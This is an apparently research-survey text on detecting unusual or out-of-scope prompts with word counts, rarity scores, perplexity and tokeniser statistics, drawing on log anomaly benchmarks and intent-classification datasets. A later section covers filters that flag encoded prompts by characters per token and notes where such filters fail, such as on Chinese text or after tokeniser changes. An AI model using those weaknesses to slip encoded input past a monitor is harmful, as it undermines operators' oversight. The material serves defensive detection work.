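On a desktop computer, the OOV detector and the Rarity Model each took 3.6 seconds to score the 4.5 million test lines of BGL by their words. KMeans took 4.0 seconds and Isolation Forest took 25. Preparing the BGL data took about 47 seconds, which brings the total for either of the first two detectors to roughly 11 microseconds per line. Across the seven datasets, building and vectorising the terms took an average of 31 seconds for words, 104 for event IDs and 186 for trigrams. Trigrams had the same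 mean AUROC as words, 0.656, so the extra time is worthwhile only on some datasets.

Both detectors are part of LogLead, a free tool for comparing log detectors. In *LogLead*, Mäntylä, Wang and Nyyssölä (2023) also timed embeddings from BERT, an early language model. These took 236 seconds for 223,666 HDFS lines, or about a millisecond per line, on a different computer with two graphics processors. Five classifiers trained on labelled HDFS data had a lower average F1 score with embeddings (0.850) than with plain words (0.964).

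A hundredfold difference in speed matters to a company whose systems write billions of log lines, but much less for a chatbot, because a millisecond is negligible compared with the time a large language model takes to reply. For prompts, the stronger argument for word counts is that an operator can see which words caused a flag.

### How closed the vocabulary of a log is

In *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing*, Le and Zhang (2021) counted unseen words while developing a detector called NeuralLog. They sorted the logs by time, took the vocabulary of the first 80% and checked the remaining 20% against it. Only 6.7% of the later messages in BGL and 1.7% in Thunderbird contained an unseen word. Ordinary language is much less predictable, and at the 4% rate of unseen words used earlier for chat messages, about a third of ten-word prompts would contain at least one.

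However, the vocabulary of BGL is closed only in this sense. When Le and Zhang used the first 60% of the log as the reference, 94% of the distinct words in the rest were unseen, but these were concentrated in 8.5% of the messages. Le and Zhang don't mention replacing numbers, so many of the new words are probably addresses and identifiers, which normalisation would partly remove. In customer messages, by contrast, new words are spread among names, typing errors and unusual topics.

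When faults are rare, flagging even 1.7% of messages can produce mostly false alarms. The part of Thunderbird that Le and Zhang used has about 9.9 million lines, so its last fifth contains roughly 34,000 messages with an unseen word. The whole part has only 4,934 anomalies. If a rule flagged every message with an unseen word, at least 85% of the messages it flagged would be false alarms, even if it caught every fault. This can happen even when a detector's AUROC is near 1.

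### Are the benchmarks too easy?

The near-perfect results on supercomputer logs are largely due to the type of faults those logs contain. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) classifies more than 99% of the anomalies in Thunderbird and Spirit as template anomalies, which a detector can recognise from the message template alone. Removing the labelled faults from the reference corpus creates much of the novelty that the OOV detector finds, because it also removes any template that occurs only in faults. Such a template then counts as new in the test data, however often it occurred before.

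Without this step, fewer faults look new. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) divided BGL into blocks of 100 lines and compared the last 30% with everything before it, including earlier faults. Of the 2,746 templates in the log, 1,222 first appeared in the later part, but only 55.5% of the anomalous blocks contained one of them, so looking for new templates would miss at least the other 44.5%. New templates also often reused old words, and only 418 of the 1,222 had no word in common with the earlier templates.

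Xiao and colleagues found only 29 templates in HDFS, and when they split the data at random, 99.95% of the test sessions had exactly the same template counts as some training session. With so few templates, almost every session, faulty or not, contains only known words. This keeps false alarms down but doesn't help the OOV detector find faults, which probably explains why it did so poorly on HDFS.

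Stricter splits between training and test data lowered the scores of all six detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested. They measured average precision, which is high when the anomalies come first in a list sorted by score. On HDFS, average precision fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.87 when no test session could repeat a training pattern. On BGL, it fell from at least 0.91 to between 0.21 and 0.68 with a chronological split. These detectors learned from labelled faults, so the drop may not apply to word counts. Nyyssölä and colleagues found that shuffling helped a detector trained on labels but made almost no difference to the four that don't use them.

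*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2023) examines six public datasets and concludes that high detection rates on them don't require advanced techniques. In HDFS, for example, every sequence shorter than the shortest normal one is an anomaly, and Mäntylä and colleagues added a simple length measure to their tool based on this finding. Simple methods should therefore work well on similar logs, but the benchmarks are weak evidence about other kinds of text. *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) cites a recommendation to use ADFA-LD instead, because its anomalies are harder to detect. Nyyssölä and colleagues couldn't include that dataset because it contains only numerical IDs, not words.

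*Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested both detectors on measurements from simulated cloud systems, such as processor load and memory use, without the accompanying log text. The OOV detector found 12.7% of the anomalies, and the Rarity Model flagged 98.1% of the normal cases. These results therefore don't count against using the detectors on words.

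### What prompts would have to share with logs

The log results apply to prompts only if the operator has a clean reference corpus. Nyyssölä and colleagues suggest using logs from days when engineers know that a system ran normally. A bank has no equivalent days for its customer messages, because some customers are always sending off-topic ones. Staff could remove those by hand, but the resulting corpus would be small and would lack more of the ordinary vocabulary. Under Heaps' law as fitted to Reuters articles, about 6% of words are still new after 100,000 words, compared with 1.9% after a million.

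An OOV rate of 6% in harmless data may already be too high for detecting anomalies by counting unseen words. Wressnegger, Schwenk and colleagues (2013), in *A Close Look on n-Grams in Intrusion Detection*, studied when a detector can find attacks by looking for unseen n-grams, which are sequences of n characters or other symbols. They call the expected share of unseen n-grams in harmless data "perturbation". For single words, this is the OOV rate of ordinary text. In four of the five datasets they compared, including web requests and file transfers, perturbation fell almost to zero as the training data grew. In records of what JavaScript programs did while running, it stayed at 5–10%, because programmers can invent any variable name or text string. Wressnegger and colleagues judge anomaly detection very difficult at that level. They measured sequences of three symbols, which are new more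 often than single words, so the figure isn't an exact limit for OOV counts.

They recommend replacing names and strings with general placeholders. A second JavaScript dataset prepared this way had almost no perturbation. But they warn that too much simplification can make harmless and harmful data look the same. A bank could safely replace amounts, dates and account numbers. If it also replaced every unfamiliar name, "apixaban" would become a placeholder, and the drug prompt would lose much of what made it stand out.

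For these detectors to work, OOD prompts must also contain new words, which is the hardest condition for an operator to influence. Logs often meet it because programmers write separate messages for separate faults, but not always. *Unsupervised Log Anomaly Detection with Few Unique Tokens* (Sulc, Eichler and Wilksen, 2023) examined logs from the European XFEL particle accelerator, where anomalies were often unusual sequences of known events. It therefore modelled the order of messages instead of relying on unknown terms.

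Customers don't necessarily use new words when they raise a new subject. Prompts most resemble logs when another program writes them by inserting a few details into a fixed template. An unseen word in the fixed part would be a clear sign that someone had changed the program or that it had malfunctioned. Free text inserted into the template would be as hard to judge as any other prompt.

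## Experiments on text with a known shift

Unlike some logs, ordinary text has no fault labels, so researchers build tests from two collections of text. They treat one as in-distribution, mix in texts from the other, and check whether a detector can tell them apart. Because they chose the collections, they know each text's source and roughly what kind of shift separates the two. Most of these experiments test methods related to the OOV count and the rarity score, such as perplexity or classifiers based on word counts, so the results apply only partly to that count and score.

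### Perplexity and classifier confidence

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets, 12 with mainly a background shift and two with a semantic shift. The first detector scored each text by its perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on the in-distribution texts. The second used RoBERTa, a model fine-tuned to sort the in-distribution texts into their categories, and flagged a text when the highest probability RoBERTa gave to any category was low.

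Both models have 110 to 120 million parameters, far fewer than a current chatbot. Each was fine-tuned for one narrow task, so "in-distribution" means text from that task.

These are six of the 14 results, given as AUROCs. The last column is for a classifier that had already seen labelled OOD texts:

| Reference texts | OOD texts | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence | Word counts with OOD labels |
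|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | IMDB (full film reviews) | background | 0.979 | 0.662 | 1.000 |
| SST-2 | Yelp (reviews of businesses) | background | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 |
| IMDB | Yelp | background | 0.779 | 0.671 | 1.000 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | RTE (sentence pairs from other sources) | background | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.967 |
| HuffPost news, five largest categories | the other 36 categories | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
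| Wikipedia, four classes of article | the other ten classes | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |

Perplexity detected 11 of the 12 background shifts better than classifier confidence did, but classifier confidence was better on both semantic shifts. A classifier learns to ignore whatever doesn't help it choose a category, such as whether a review is about a film or a restaurant. Perplexity depends on every word, so a change of style or setting raises it easily, but a new category written in the same style may not raise it.

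The middling AUROCs came with very high false alarm rates. At the threshold that caught 95% of the OOD texts, perplexity flagged 70% of the ordinary texts for IMDB against Yelp and 88% for the news categories, compared with 9% for SST-2 against IMDB.

A detector can be nearly perfect at flagging texts that the model handles well. Perplexity separated SST-2 sentences from Yelp reviews almost completely, but the classifier trained on SST-2 labeled 93.8% of the SST-2 sentences and 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly. Perplexity separated RTE from SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, about as well, and there the classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. A bank whose assistant refused every prompt in unfamiliar wording would turn away many customers it could have helped, such as the one who typed "lost ma caird".

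The choice of reference also matters. MNLI contains several genres, and Arora and colleagues compared five of them in both directions. Perplexity detected articles from the online magazine *Slate* with an AUROC of 0.816 when fiction was the reference, but the AUROC was only 0.606 for detecting fiction when *Slate* was the reference. A likely reason is that magazine articles are more varied, and texts from a high-entropy reference already score high themselves. The archive of a general-purpose assistant would be more varied still.

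Finally, the experiments confirm that a detector should average word scores instead of adding them up when texts differ in length. When Arora and colleagues used the total log probability of each text, with IMDB reviews as the reference and the much shorter SST-2 sentences as the OOD texts, the AUROC fell from 0.969 to nearly zero. A larger model doesn't help. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.008 for separating SST-2 sentences from long newsgroup posts by total likelihood under Llama 2, a model about 60 times as large as GPT-2.

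### What word counts achieve with labelled examples

The last column of the table is the most informative one for word counting. To estimate how well any detector could do, Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the word counts of 80% of the test texts, each labeled as in-distribution or OOD, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The classifier learned one weight per word, so it could learn, for example, that "restaurant" points to Yelp and "movie" to IMDB.

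No operator could deploy this classifier, because it needs labelled examples of the texts that are supposed to be unexpected. But it gives an idea of how much information the words contain without their order. Its AUROC on the 12 background shifts was between 0.967 and 1, so for these pairs word counts contain nearly everything a detector needs. The difficulty without labels is identifying which words matter.

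On the news categories the same classifier reached only 0.720. At the threshold that caught 95% of the articles from new categories, it also flagged 80% of the ordinary ones. The rarity score will probably do worse. It is also a weighted sum of word counts, divided by the length of the text, but its weights depend only on how common each word is in the reference corpus, while the classifier's weights were fitted to labelled examples.

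The 0.720 isn't a strict upper limit. RoBERTa's confidence reached 0.789 without OOD labels, and a larger labelled sample might have improved the word weights. The logistic regression also has no weight for words missing from its training sample, whereas an OOV count would include them. But the articles from new categories probably don't differ mainly in words so rare that the classifier never saw them.

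The Wikipedia result shows that semantic shifts aren't always hard to detect with word counts. The classes in that dataset don't overlap, and each probably has its own vocabulary. An article about a plant uses words that an article about a company doesn't. The categories of a single news site probably share more words. If a bank used these detectors, a question about drugs would resemble the Wikipedia case, while a question about leaving a job would be closer to the news case because it probably shares more words with banking questions.

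### Repetition and small edits

Arora and colleagues also used test sets designed to expose weaknesses in language models, and perplexity sometimes did far worse than guessing on them. In one set, the phrase "and true is true" appears five times at the end of the first sentence of each MNLI pair. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196 because the altered pairs usually had lower perplexity than the originals. A language model easily predicts a phrase that has already occurred, so the repetition lowers the average surprise per token.

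The rarity score would probably fail on this set too, but for a different reason. The added phrase consists of common words, which lower the average. If a 20-word text averages 6.0 and the 20 added words average 4.0, the score drops to 5.0. The OOV count wouldn't change.

Two other sets repeat most of a sentence instead of a stock phrase. One pairs each sentence with a near copy that replaces one word with its antonym, and the other tests reasoning about numbers. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.045 on the first and 0.275 on the second. In principle, the rarity score should do better because it is an average over words, and repeating a sentence doesn't change that average. But it would detect these texts only if their words were also rarer than usual.

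Perplexity also missed a spelling error in a single word, with an AUROC of 0.439. An OOV count should do better on such texts, since a misspelt word is usually unseen. No method worked well on film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the verdict. Perplexity reached 0.535, classifier confidence 0.637 and the word-count classifier with labels 0.775. An OOV count would not detect a change from "best" to "worst", since both words are common.

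### Predicting a model's mistakes

The vocabulary drift that Chang and colleagues measure is the closest relative of the rarity score in these experiments. For a text with m content words, it is

vocabulary drift = −(1/m) × [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂) + … + ln P(wₘ)]

where P(w) is the share of the training data's content words that are w. Leaving out words such as "the" and "of" keeps differences in grammar from affecting the score. By design, the measure ignores similarity of meaning, so "The beagle was ecstatic" counts as far from "The dog was happy".

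Chang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa models on Amazon reviews from 43 product categories, Amazon reviews from each year between 2001 and 2015, and MNLI pairs from five genres. They tested each model on other categories, later years or other genres. They then used a logistic regression, fitted only on texts from the model's own domain, to convert the drift of each new text into a probability that the model would answer correctly.

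In this experiment, AUROC instead measures how well drift predicts mistakes. It is the probability that a text the model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. The second figure in each cell below is the error in predicting a model's accuracy on a whole dataset, as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy stays the same, so lower is better.

| Measure | Product categories | Review years | MNLI genres |
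|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary drift alone | 0.570; 52% | 0.571; 106% | 0.500; 82% |
| Vocabulary, structure and word meaning combined | 0.601; 52% | 0.596; 85% | 0.531; 81% |
| Embedding distance before fine-tuning | 0.558; 94% | 0.559; 92% | 0.508; 108% |
| Embedding distance after fine-tuning | 0.822; 82% | 0.834; 237% | 0.683; 142% |

Vocabulary drift was nearly useless for single texts. Its AUROC was 0.57, meaning it ranked a right and a wrong answer in the correct order 57% of the time, and on MNLI it did no better than chance. The combined measures were only slightly better and took more compute, because the measure of word meaning requires a neural network. Embeddings had no advantage either until they were fine-tuned for the task.

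For whole datasets, this order was reversed, and the combined measures predicted accuracy better than fine-tuned embeddings on all three kinds of data, as in the transfer from telephone transcripts to fiction described earlier. On product categories, vocabulary drift alone did as well as the combination.

These successes are modest, because there was little accuracy loss to predict. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 point across product categories, 0.2 points across years and 1.8 points across genres. On the review years, vocabulary drift alone predicted accuracy less well than assuming no change. An operator could reasonably add vocabulary drift to a monthly report, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to trust one answer. Chang and colleagues recommend fine-tuned embeddings for ranking individual texts, but a bank that rents a model and can't see its internal states can't use them.

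Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, also predicted losses in accuracy, using all 506 pairings of a training collection and a different test collection from 23 collections of reviews. Always guessing the average loss gave a mean error of 5.2 percentage points. One measure, how well a second classifier could distinguish texts in the training collection from texts in the test collection, reduced the error to 2.5 points. Applying the same measure to the first classifier's internal representations of the texts reduced it to 2.2.

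They then put a meaningless tag at the start of every text, one for the old domain and another for the new, which made the domains very easy to distinguish without affecting the task. On the altered data, guessing the average loss was off by 4.35 points. Predictions from the second classifier were now no better than that guess, and those from internal representations were slightly worse. Predictions from the first model's own confidence, after a correction for overconfidence, were off by only 2.8 points.

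An OOV count has the same weakness. If an update to the bank's app added the word "sentfromapp" to every message, every prompt would contain an unseen word, even though customers would be asking the same things. Normalisation can remove a tag like this once someone has noticed it.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, looked for similarity measures that track accuracy without using the trained model. A distance between sentence embeddings tracked accuracy most consistently, in 10 of 12 cases. However, they compared samples of only 20 texts, and some of their accuracies look wrong. Their model trained on IMDB classified 17% of SST-2 sentences correctly in a task with two possible answers, while Arora and colleagues measured 89% for the same transfer. Swapped labels seem the most likely explanation, so the ranking of measures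 is weak evidence.

### Requests outside a system's scope

Customer-service assistants provide a test much closer to the bank's problem. Many sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as transferring money or checking a balance, and have to recognise requests that fit none of these intents. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, created a dataset for this purpose, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests.

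Crowd workers wrote both the valid and the out-of-scope requests. Some out-of-scope requests were failed attempts to express one of the 150 intents, and others were responses to prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the requests written to be out of scope actually were, so experts had to check them. The resulting out-of-scope requests are similar in style to the valid ones, for example "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". A word like "labeled" might be missing from the valid requests, but "mom" appears in them because one of the 150 intents is sending a text message, and people text their mothers.

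As one baseline, Larson and colleagues trained a support vector machine using only the word counts of 15,000 valid requests and 100 out-of-scope ones. It assigned 91% of valid test requests to the right intent but recognised only 14.5% of the out-of-scope requests. BERT, which takes word order and context into account, scored 96.9% and 40.3%. With 250 out-of-scope training examples, the share of out-of-scope requests recognised rose to 29.8% for the support vector machine and 59.2% for BERT.

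So a request's words were good evidence of which valid intent it had, but poor evidence that it had none. The support vector machine also had an advantage over the OOV count and the rarity score, because it learned from real out-of-scope examples. But it had to choose among 151 categories, and a separate yes-or-no step worked better. With that step and thousands of Wikipedia sentences as additional out-of-scope examples, a classifier using word counts recognised 37.7% of out-of-scope requests and BERT recognised 40.4%. Much of BERT's lead disappeared, though both still missed most of these requests.

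### Detectors built on larger language models

Later detectors do much better on CLINC150. Zhang and colleagues apply the likelihood ratio, described earlier for two word tables, to two versions of a language model. They divide the probability of a text under the original model by its probability under the version fine-tuned on in-distribution texts. Text that is merely unusual English gets a low probability from both versions, so its rarity alone does not produce a high ratio. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) had already tried such ratios on dialogue requests with much smaller models, and introduced ROSTD, a dataset of out-of-scope requests.

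Zhang and colleagues reran older methods on the same data. SNIPS is a set of requests to a voice assistant, from which they held out requests about weather and restaurants as OOD. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total likelihood, fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Likelihood ratio, small models from 2019 | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
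| Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Embedding distance, trained with intent labels | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

CLINC150 was the hardest of the three datasets for every method that didn't use intent labels. SNIPS was easier, probably because requests about weather and restaurants contain distinctive words. Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters didn't improve the ratio on CLINC150. Labels for the 150 valid intents helped more, perhaps because they show which differences between requests matter.

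The ratio did not always beat plain likelihood on spam. On a collection of text messages, plain likelihood reached 0.960 and the ratio only 0.866, when neither had seen any spam. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words to get past filters, so their messages don't look like natural language to either version of the model. An OOV count should work well on this kind of text. On a collection of emails from the company Enron, however, plain likelihood reached only 0.721 and the ratio 0.991.

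The ratio can also fail badly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics and tried to detect general yes-or-no questions as OOD. The AUROC was 0.130 when they scored the question alone and 0.614 when they scored the model's answer. The answers were often strange, which made the questions easier to detect. For example, when asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, the model calculated a percentage of states and gave the final answer "30". For a similar model fine-tuned on law, scoring the answer instead of the question raised the AUROC from 0.246 to 0.908 on another set of questions. However, scoring the answer requires generating it first, which a filter based on word counts doesn't need to do.

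*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested embeddings from the first LLaMA models on the banking requests in CLINC150. Half of the banking intents counted as known and the other half as OOD, so both groups shared a topic. Without fine-tuning, embedding distance had an AUROC of 0.891 with the smallest model and 0.956 with the largest (65 billion parameters). Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its AUROC to 0.964. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached only 0.793 with the same distance measure.

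RoBERTa often misclassified requests about bills, such as "what are my bills this month", as requests about an account balance. LLaMA usually classified these correctly but still misclassified "what is the balance on my bills" as a question about a bank balance. A word counter would have even less information for telling the two kinds of request apart, since customers who ask about their accounts use all of these words.

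The largest LLaMA model caught 80% of the OOD banking requests at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary requests, which is a good result for such similar texts. But if OOD prompts were as rare as in the earlier example, false alarms would still far outnumber the prompts it caught.

*DROID* (2025) combines a general-language sentence encoder with one adapted to the domain, and reports F1 scores for out-of-scope requests 8–20% higher than those of earlier methods. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness that embedding distances share with the rarity score, which is that averaging over a whole text can hide a few unusual tokens. In the paper's simplest example, ordinary texts have one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while OOD texts have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), although they have no points in common. The AP-OOD detector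 learns which tokens to emphasise instead of weighting them all equally.

With a model trained to summarise BBC articles, the new detector recognised articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.690 for a standard distance between averaged embeddings. Its mean AUROC across four OOD collections was 0.989. The perplexity of the model's summaries reached only 0.638. The detector did worse with a model trained to translate English into French, averaging 0.748 across eight collections when it scored the English input, and only 0.564 on one set of news texts.

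In all these experiments, the researchers knew exactly which texts defined the reference, and a narrow task made it easy to find texts outside it. Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models mostly to future work. Besides the secrecy of training data and the several stages of training discussed earlier, they expect difficulties because these models are trained on so much text that few examples are obviously new to them.

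## Tests of subword tokenisers

An operator might apply the OOV count and the rarity score to the tokens that a language model's tokeniser already produces, instead of to words. This makes the OOV count useless and the rarity score less meaningful, because of how developers build the list of tokens.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Developers fit the tokeniser to a sample of text before they train the model, then leave it unchanged. The machine-learning author Raschka describes a simple version of the procedure:

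1. Write the text as bytes, the 256 values with which computers store all text. Unaccented English letters, digits, spaces and basic punctuation marks take one byte each, while accented letters, other scripts and emoji take two to four bytes per character.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new symbol and record the merge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary has the planned size.

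Tokenisers usually split the text into words first, so that common phrases such as "it is" don't become single tokens, as *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) explains. Take a tiny sample that contains "bank" five times, "thank" three times and "an" twice. The first three merges are:

| Merge | Occurrences | "bank" becomes | "thank" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + n | 10 | b, an, k | t, h, an, k |
| an + k | 8 | b, ank | t, h, ank |
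| b + ank | 5 | bank | t, h, ank |

The tokeniser splits a new word by starting from single bytes and applying the recorded merges in the same order. "Apixaban" contains "an" but not "ank", so it becomes a, p, i, x, a, b, an. Real tokenisers have many more merges. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of seven tokenisers, lists vocabularies from 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 to 262,145 for Google's Gemma 3.

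Merging adds tokens to the vocabulary but never removes the single bytes. The tokeniser can therefore encode any string, including the name of a drug that doesn't exist yet, one byte at a time if necessary. Every token it produces is in the vocabulary, so the out-of-vocabulary (OOV) count is zero for every possible prompt.

Some tokenisers are exceptions because they lack part of the byte alphabet. *TokEval* (2026) describes three of them and notes that a widely used software library leaves out the fallback to bytes by default. One missing byte was the carriage return, a line-ending character that occurred in 3.2% of the test documents containing code. *Inherited Weights* (2026), a study of how tokenisation affects speakers of different languages, reports that other tokenisers can turn a long passage in an unfamiliar script into a single "unknown" token. In these cases an OOV count can exceed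 zero, but it detects unusual characters rather than unusual words.

An operator could also count tokens that never occurred in its own archive. This count isn't always zero, since 9,000 words of bank messages contain only a small fraction of a modern tokeniser's vocabulary. But it can flag common words and miss rare ones. "Restaurant" is probably a single token that the bank's archive lacks, whereas a rare name breaks into short pieces, many of which the archive contains.

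### A rare drug name in pieces

*Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* (Funnell, Petousis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a US death record that misspelt flualprazolam, a rare sedative, as "fluaprazolam". The tokeniser of BioClinicalBERT, a medical version of BERT, split the misspelling into flu, ap, raz, ola and m. This tokeniser uses WordPiece, which is related to BPE and also builds unfamiliar words from known pieces. "Flu" is an everyday word, and the other pieces turn up when the tokeniser splits other unusual names.

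A rarity score over tokens therefore understates how rare the word is. With invented but plausible frequencies for a web-scale corpus, the scores are:

| Unit | Frequency | −ln f |
|---|---|---|
| fluaprazolam | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 |
| flu | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 |
| ap | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| raz | 1 in 50,000 | 10.8 |
| ola | 1 in 20,000 | 9.9 |
| m | 1 in 2,000 | 7.6 |

The name's five pieces have an average score of 9.8, the same as a word that occurs once in 18,000 words. In a three-word question whose other two words score 7.0 each, the rarity score is 11.6 over words but 9.0 over tokens. The difference almost disappears in a 20-word message (7.7 against 7.6), because the name counts as five tokens in the token average but only one word in the word average. A token score can't distinguish this name from a surname made of similar pieces, even if the surname is a thousand times as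 common.

Even the single bytes that a tokeniser uses only when its vocabulary lacks a character are not especially rare. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 540 MB of public text in 33 languages through the tokeniser of Qwen3.8, an open model. Under their assumed mixture of training text, the median byte of this kind accounts for about 19 in every million tokens, giving a rarity score of 10.9.

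Counts of whole words show much more, because they separate absent and rare words from common ones. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked up 653 drug names in the public training corpus of OLMo 3. Of these, 37 never occurred, another 21 occurred fewer than ten times, and 28 occurred at least a million times.

The number of tokens in a word is a poor substitute for such a table because it depends on the tokeniser's training text. "Hematopoietic" takes six tokens in GPT-2's tokeniser and one in that of *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), while "Schwarzenegger" takes one in GPT-2's and five in GPT-NeoX-20B's. Mo and colleagues also checked whether awkward splits explain why models guess a drug's properties from the ending of its name, such as "-cillin", but found no significant correlation for any of three models.

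### Words, sequences of tokens, or token length

The simplest remedy is to count whole words before tokenisation, as the log detectors do. But this needs a word table for the right reference distribution, and developers rarely release one for pretraining data. Chinese and Thai also need a separate program to split the text into words, because they are written without spaces between words.

Another option is to count sequences of tokens. The tokens "raz" and "ola" may both be common while "raz" followed by "ola" is rare. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) found that unlikely pairs can cause hallucinations even when the model has seen both tokens often.

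The drawback is that ordinary prompts also contain many new sequences. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 40 billion pairs, and no bank's archive covers more than a small fraction of them. Pairs might not even be enough to detect the job prompt, because "Should I", "I leave", "leave my" and "my job" could all occur in banking messages. Only the longer sequence "leave my job" is likely to be new, but many harmless three-word sequences are likely to be new too.

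An operator can also measure how long the tokens are:

characters per token = number of characters in the prompt / number of tokens

This requires no reference corpus, or even access to the tokeniser if the model's provider reports how many tokens a prompt contains.

### What characters per token detects

BPE gives long tokens to strings that were frequent in the tokeniser's sample, so it splits scrambled text into short ones. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, used this to detect encoded prompts. They transformed about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets in five ways each, such as reversing the text or converting it to binary digits, to make about 100,000 encoded versions. In one example, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after letter substitution, so its characters per token fell from 4.8 to 2.1.

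For each of four tokenisers, they chose the threshold that best separated plain from encoded prompts:

| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy for single encodings | Accuracy for all encodings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4–99.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4–99.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7–99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1–99.4% | 99.7% |

Zychlinski and Kainan seem to have set the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. This can hardly have inflated the results, because they had only one number to adjust and 120,000 texts.

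For each tokeniser, four of the five encodings gave the same accuracy, which was 99.6% for GPT-4o. The most likely reason is that the filter caught nearly every prompt in these encodings, and that the errors were plain prompts below the threshold. Each comparison included equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, so 99.6% accuracy would then mean a false alarm rate of about 0.8%.

Characters per token also distinguished plain from encoded prompts better than perplexity did, at least on a plot. The perplexities of the two kinds of prompt overlapped under three small language models, and adding characters per token clearly separated the two groups.

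These results show that the measure separates scrambled or encoded strings from ordinary prompts. The study did not test whether it also detects fluent prompts on unfamiliar subjects. The ordinary prompts cover a computer game, ethical dilemmas and science exhibits, and about 99% of them scored above the threshold. This is indirect evidence that the subject of a prompt barely affects the measure, and fluent rewording should not affect it much either.

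The bank's prompts illustrate the same thing. The token counts below assume that each everyday word is one token and each drug name is four, the average that *An Information Extraction Study* (2023) found for words in drug names with BERT's tokeniser:

| Prompt | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| is my card lost | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| does apixaban interact with naproxen | 36 | 11 | 3.27 |
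| should I leave my job | 21 | 5 | 4.20 |
| is it ok if I go | 16 | 6 | 2.67 |

The drug prompt, which is easy to catch by counting unseen words, passes at all four thresholds. The job prompt scores as more normal than the question about a lost card. The only prompt below the thresholds is a harmless question made of very short words. Zychlinski and Kainan report that their method works from a length of about three tokens, but a short prompt has few words, so long ones are less likely to offset short ones.

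Numbers cause false alarms too. Qwen's tokeniser gives every digit its own token, so "freeze card" followed by a 16-digit card number has at most 1.6 characters per token. The bank would have to remove the number and count the tokens again.

For prompts that mix plain and encoded text, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest computing the measure over a sliding window of five tokens. They give an example but don't report the method's accuracy. Such a window might pick up rare words, since the five tokens of "fluaprazolam" average 2.4 characters, but it would also flag "is it ok if I", which averages 2.6.

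A threshold is valid for only one tokeniser. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the new tokeniser could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text. Willison (2026) measured a factor of 1.46 on one long English text and 1.08 on a PDF. A factor of 1.46 would lower an unchanged prompt from 4.0 to 2.7 characters per token.

### Languages that need more tokens

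When Zychlinski and Kainan added ordinary Chinese and Arabic text, characters per token became much worse at separating ordinary from encoded prompts. For Chinese, this is mainly because one character often stands for a whole word or half of one. With Qwen3.8's tokeniser, Zhang and colleagues measured 4.37 bytes per token on Chinese web pages and 4.43 on English ones. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so a Chinese token covers only about 1.5 characters, fewer than a token covered in the English passage after letter substitution.

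Measuring bytes per token instead would remove this difference, though none of these studies tested it as a filter. It would help only where the vocabulary covers the language well. These are some of the averages that Zhang and colleagues found for web text, in bytes per token:

| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Chinese | 4.37 | 4.51 | 4.22 |
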